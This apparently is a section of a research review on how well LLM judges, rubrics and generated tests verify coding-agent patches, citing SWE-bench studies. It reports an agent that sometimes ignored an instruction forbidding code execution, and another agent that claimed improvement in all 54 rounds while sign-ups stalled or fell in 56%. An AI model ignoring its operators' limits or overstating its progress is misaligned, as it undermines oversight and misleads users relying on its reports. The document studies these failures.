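Gerek and colleagues also ranked the 15 systems by the average score of their failed patches alone. This ranking nearly matched the ranking by share of issues resolved, with a Spearman correlation of 0.968. This is good evidence that the scores contain information about a system beyond whether its patches pass.

Passing patches from the weakest system scored 0.480 higher on average than failing ones, but for the strongest system the gap was only 0.062. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a particular patch from the strongest system works.

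One explanation is that better systems' failed patches come closer to working. Of the weakest system's failed patches, 3.8% passed at least some of the tests they were supposed to fix, compared with 29.8% of the strongest system's. But scores rose with system quality just as closely among the 2,999 patches that passed none of those tests. Among these, the better systems' patches may have been closer to a solution in ways the tests didn't measure, or they may only have looked more convincing. The latter possibility would fit the web-agent results in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*.

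Failing patches from capable models often look plausible because they change the right part of the program. Kim and colleagues examined the failures of five such models in two agent systems. In 61% to 69% of these failures, the model had edited the right functions but got the fix wrong. A criterion that only checks whether the patch changes the right place would not catch these failures.

### Choosing among several patches

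An agent can attempt the same issue many times, and a judge or a set of tests can then be used to choose which patch to submit. A model writes these tests, because the hidden grading tests would give away the answer.

*R2E-Gym* (Jain, Singh and colleagues, 2025) compared tests with a judge as ways to choose among an agent's patches. The agent resolved 34.4% of SWE-bench Verified issues with a single attempt. With 26 attempts per issue, choosing by tests raised this to 43.7%, choosing with a judge to 42.8%, and combining the two to 51.0%. Picking a correct patch whenever there was one would have resolved 64.4%, so the combination achieved about 55% of the possible gain, compared with roughly 30% for either method alone.

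Combining the judge with generated tests helped because their weaknesses differ. On most issues, fewer than 20% of the tests distinguished the best correct patches from the best incorrect ones, which left many ties. A few tests passed incorrect patches and failed correct ones. The judge gave finer scores, but the agent's own remarks, such as a statement that the fix worked, sometimes swayed it. In the combined method, the judge first selects a shortlist, and the method then adds the judge's score, between 0 and 1, to the number of tests each patch passes. One extra test always outweighs the judge's score, so the score mainly breaks ties.

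This judge read the agent's full log as well as the patch. The log can include output from programs the agent ran, so the judge was in effect assessing a recorded run. Its result fell from 42.8% to 37.6% when it read only the patch. This drop doesn't show how much the judge relied on the agent's remarks, because removing the log also removed real evidence.

Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, introduced the rubric method that Gerek and colleagues later adapted. Their judge saw only the issue, the rubric and the final patch. The table shows the share of issues resolved after choosing from 16 patches by each of two models:

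| How the patch was chosen | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-Coder |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 22.6% | 39.6% |
| Closest in wording to the other patches | 33.2% | 47.6% |
| Tests written by a model | 33.6% | 49.0% |
| Judge without a rubric | 37.1% | 50.2% |
| Judge with a rubric | 40.6% | 54.2% |
| Perfect choice | 51.4% | 65.6% |

Judging patches by reading them with a rubric worked better than running tests, but the tests in this comparison were weak. They did barely better than picking the patch most similar to the others, which requires no understanding of the code. The result therefore supports rubrics only over hastily generated tests. The comparison still relied on hidden tests to determine which patches were correct.

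A judge that is good at choosing the best of several patches can still be bad at scoring them. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) compared two judges that raised the share of resolved issues by 4.7 and 4.5 percentage points. When the researchers used the judges' scores as rewards for training a coding model, the model improved steadily with one judge, but training collapsed with the other. A judge can choose well just by ranking a correct patch first, but training uses every score, and the judge that made training collapse often gave high scores to bad patches and low scores to good ones.

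Their final judge, which also reads full logs, raised one model's score from 51.6% to 62.0% and a stronger model's from 67.0% to 74.6%. Using the judge alongside test results in training improved the trained model by three points. *R2E-Gym* also found that using both sources of evidence worked best.

A judge can also predict test results without running the tests, as the one in *SWE-World* (2026) does before giving a verdict. Choosing among eight patches, it raised the share of resolved issues from 55.0% to 68.2%, while two earlier judges reached about 59.5%. Asking for specific predictions may make a judge follow the code more closely, much as a rubric does.

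### Does running code help the agent that writes it?

Coding agents usually run their code as they work. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *To Run or Not to Run*, tested how much this helps by giving three agents the same 200 issues and varying how much they could run code. Half of the issues came from SWE-bench Verified and half from SWE-bench Lite, another subset of the benchmark.

| Agent | Issues | Resolved without execution | Resolved with execution |
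|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Lite | 63% | 64% |
| Claude Code | Verified | 64% | 67% |
| Codex | Lite | 74% | 73% |
| Codex | Verified | 73% | 75% |
| OpenCode | Lite | 7% | 6% |
| OpenCode | Verified | 13% | 14% |

None of the differences was statistically significant, but each row covers only 100 issues. The researchers could establish that the true difference was under five points in only one of the six rows, so execution could still have a modest benefit. Claude Code used less than half as many tokens without execution.

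The ban on execution relied mostly on an instruction, which Claude Code sometimes ignored. When Lin and colleagues blocked the commands, it resolved 63% of the Verified issues, nearly the same as without the block.

The experiment is about writing patches, not judging them. An agent that couldn't run the project could still read all of it, and the evaluator ran the hidden tests on every finished patch, so the small difference doesn't mean that reading could replace those tests.

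Lin and colleagues' results suggest that the agents' own tests were of little use for judging whether a patch was correct. They looked at issues that an agent failed both with and without execution, and in which it had run tests after its first edit. At least one test run had passed in 81% of these cases for Claude Code and 100% for Codex, but in only 11% for OpenCode, which used a much weaker model. The percentages are approximate, because the table behind them lists 84 failures for Claude Code, although it failed only 69 issues with execution.

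A check that most failures can pass is weak evidence of success. Suppose an agent resolves 65 of 100 issues, and its own tests pass at least once on all 65 and on 81% of the other 35. Among the issues with a passing test, the share it has really resolved is

$$\frac{65}{65 + 0.81 \times 35} \approx 0.70$$

A passing test raises the chance that the patch is correct only from 65% to 70%. Running a patch is only as informative as the test, and an agent that has misunderstood the issue will probably write a test with the same misunderstanding.

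### An agent that always reported progress

An agent's opinion of its own work can be even less informative. In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, Park and Choi (2026) had an agent repeatedly edit a website's sign-up pages to attract more sign-ups. A separate program, which the agent couldn't access, simulated visitors and counted how many signed up. The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 rounds, but the number of sign-ups stayed the same or fell in 56% of them.

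In one run, the first three edits raised sign-ups from 33 to 104. The agent then added testimonials and other features that it expected to help, and sign-ups fell to 91. A system that relied on the agent's expectations would have recorded all six edits as improvements.

A stronger model, also tested as a judge, accepted 40% of the edits that didn't help and rejected 37.5% of those that did, even though it could read the complete files, every change and its own earlier verdicts. It could calculate the length of a page but not how the simulated visitors would respond to a longer one.

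When Park and Choi replaced the goal with a written list of requirements, such as an email field and exactly three steps, the same judge made no mistakes. Whether an edit succeeded now depended only on things the judge could read. This was a small pilot with three runs per arrangement, but it distinguishes unusually clearly between the judge's ability and the information it has.

The simulator wasn't always a better guide than the judge to what a business would want. When the agent removed email verification, simulated sign-ups rose, but the judge rejected the edit because it would add unverified accounts. Many website owners would probably agree with the judge.

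### When the tests are wrong

So far, the test results have served as the correct answers, but some SWE-bench tests are faulty. In an audit published in February 2026 and cited by Gerek and colleagues, OpenAI examined 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model didn't solve consistently. It found serious problems with the tests or task descriptions in 59.4% of them. These tasks were unusually hard, so the rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. Even if every other task were sound, about 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16%, would have a serious problem.

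Some tests reject valid patches. For example, one Django issue reports a crash when someone enters an out-of-range year. Thirteen of the 15 systems wrote patches that handle this error like other malformed dates. The test requires the exact text "0-0-0", which the issue never mentions, and all 15 patches failed. The judge gave nine of them a perfect score. The comparison with tests counts those nine scores as errors, but they seem to have been right. Scripts that grade desktop tasks make similar mistakes.

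Tests can also accept a faulty patch. In another Django issue, the task was to stop a default sort order from affecting how the program groups database records. One patch also removed the effect of sort orders that a programmer requests explicitly, but it passed because the tests didn't check for this. The rubric did include the requirement, and the judge identified the fault. It gave the patch 0.083, compared with 0.958 for the reference, but most of that gap came from other criteria, some of which were too narrow or marked incorrectly.

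Raghavendra and colleagues examined patches that passed the tests but scored poorly on the rubric. GPT-5 classified 54% of the failed criteria as pointing to plausible problems, such as an unusual input that the patch didn't handle. It classified the other 46% as redundant, too specific or otherwise unhelpful. No human experts made these classifications, so the percentages are rough, but they suggest that neither the tests nor the rubric should always be trusted over the other.

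This makes an AUROC of 0.826 harder to interpret. Faulty tests may have made the judge look worse, but they could also have made it look better where the rubric and the tests included the same unnecessary requirement. To find out, people would have to examine a random sample of disagreements. Gerek and colleagues describe selected cases, which show that each kind of error occurs but not how often.

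### From code to everyday instructions

A repository contains much of what a reader of household instructions has to guess. Its files describe most of the starting state ($s_0$), and the rules of the programming language determine what each line does ($\gamma$). An agent writing a rubric for a patch can look up every place where the program uses a function, whereas an agent writing one for making tea has no particular kitchen to explore and can only write criteria for a typical one.

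The method should transfer best to tasks whose facts are written down somewhere, though the studies of code don't test this. For the parking permit, an agent could read the council's current rules and write criteria for the £55 fee and the employer's letter. A cheaper judge could then score hundreds of sets of instructions without looking up the rules each time.

The accuracy figures for code patches don't transfer to everyday instructions, which may be easier or harder to judge. A computer follows a program literally, so one badly formed line can stop it, whereas a cook will ignore a misplaced word. But a cook may also need to know when the onions are soft enough, and that information isn't in any file.

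Combining a judge with partial checks is more promising. A syntax checker would have caught the Astropy error without running the program, and a short script can compare a recipe's ingredients with its steps. These checks can't show that a procedure works, but they catch faults that a judge may overlook, and their results don't depend on how convincing the text sounds.
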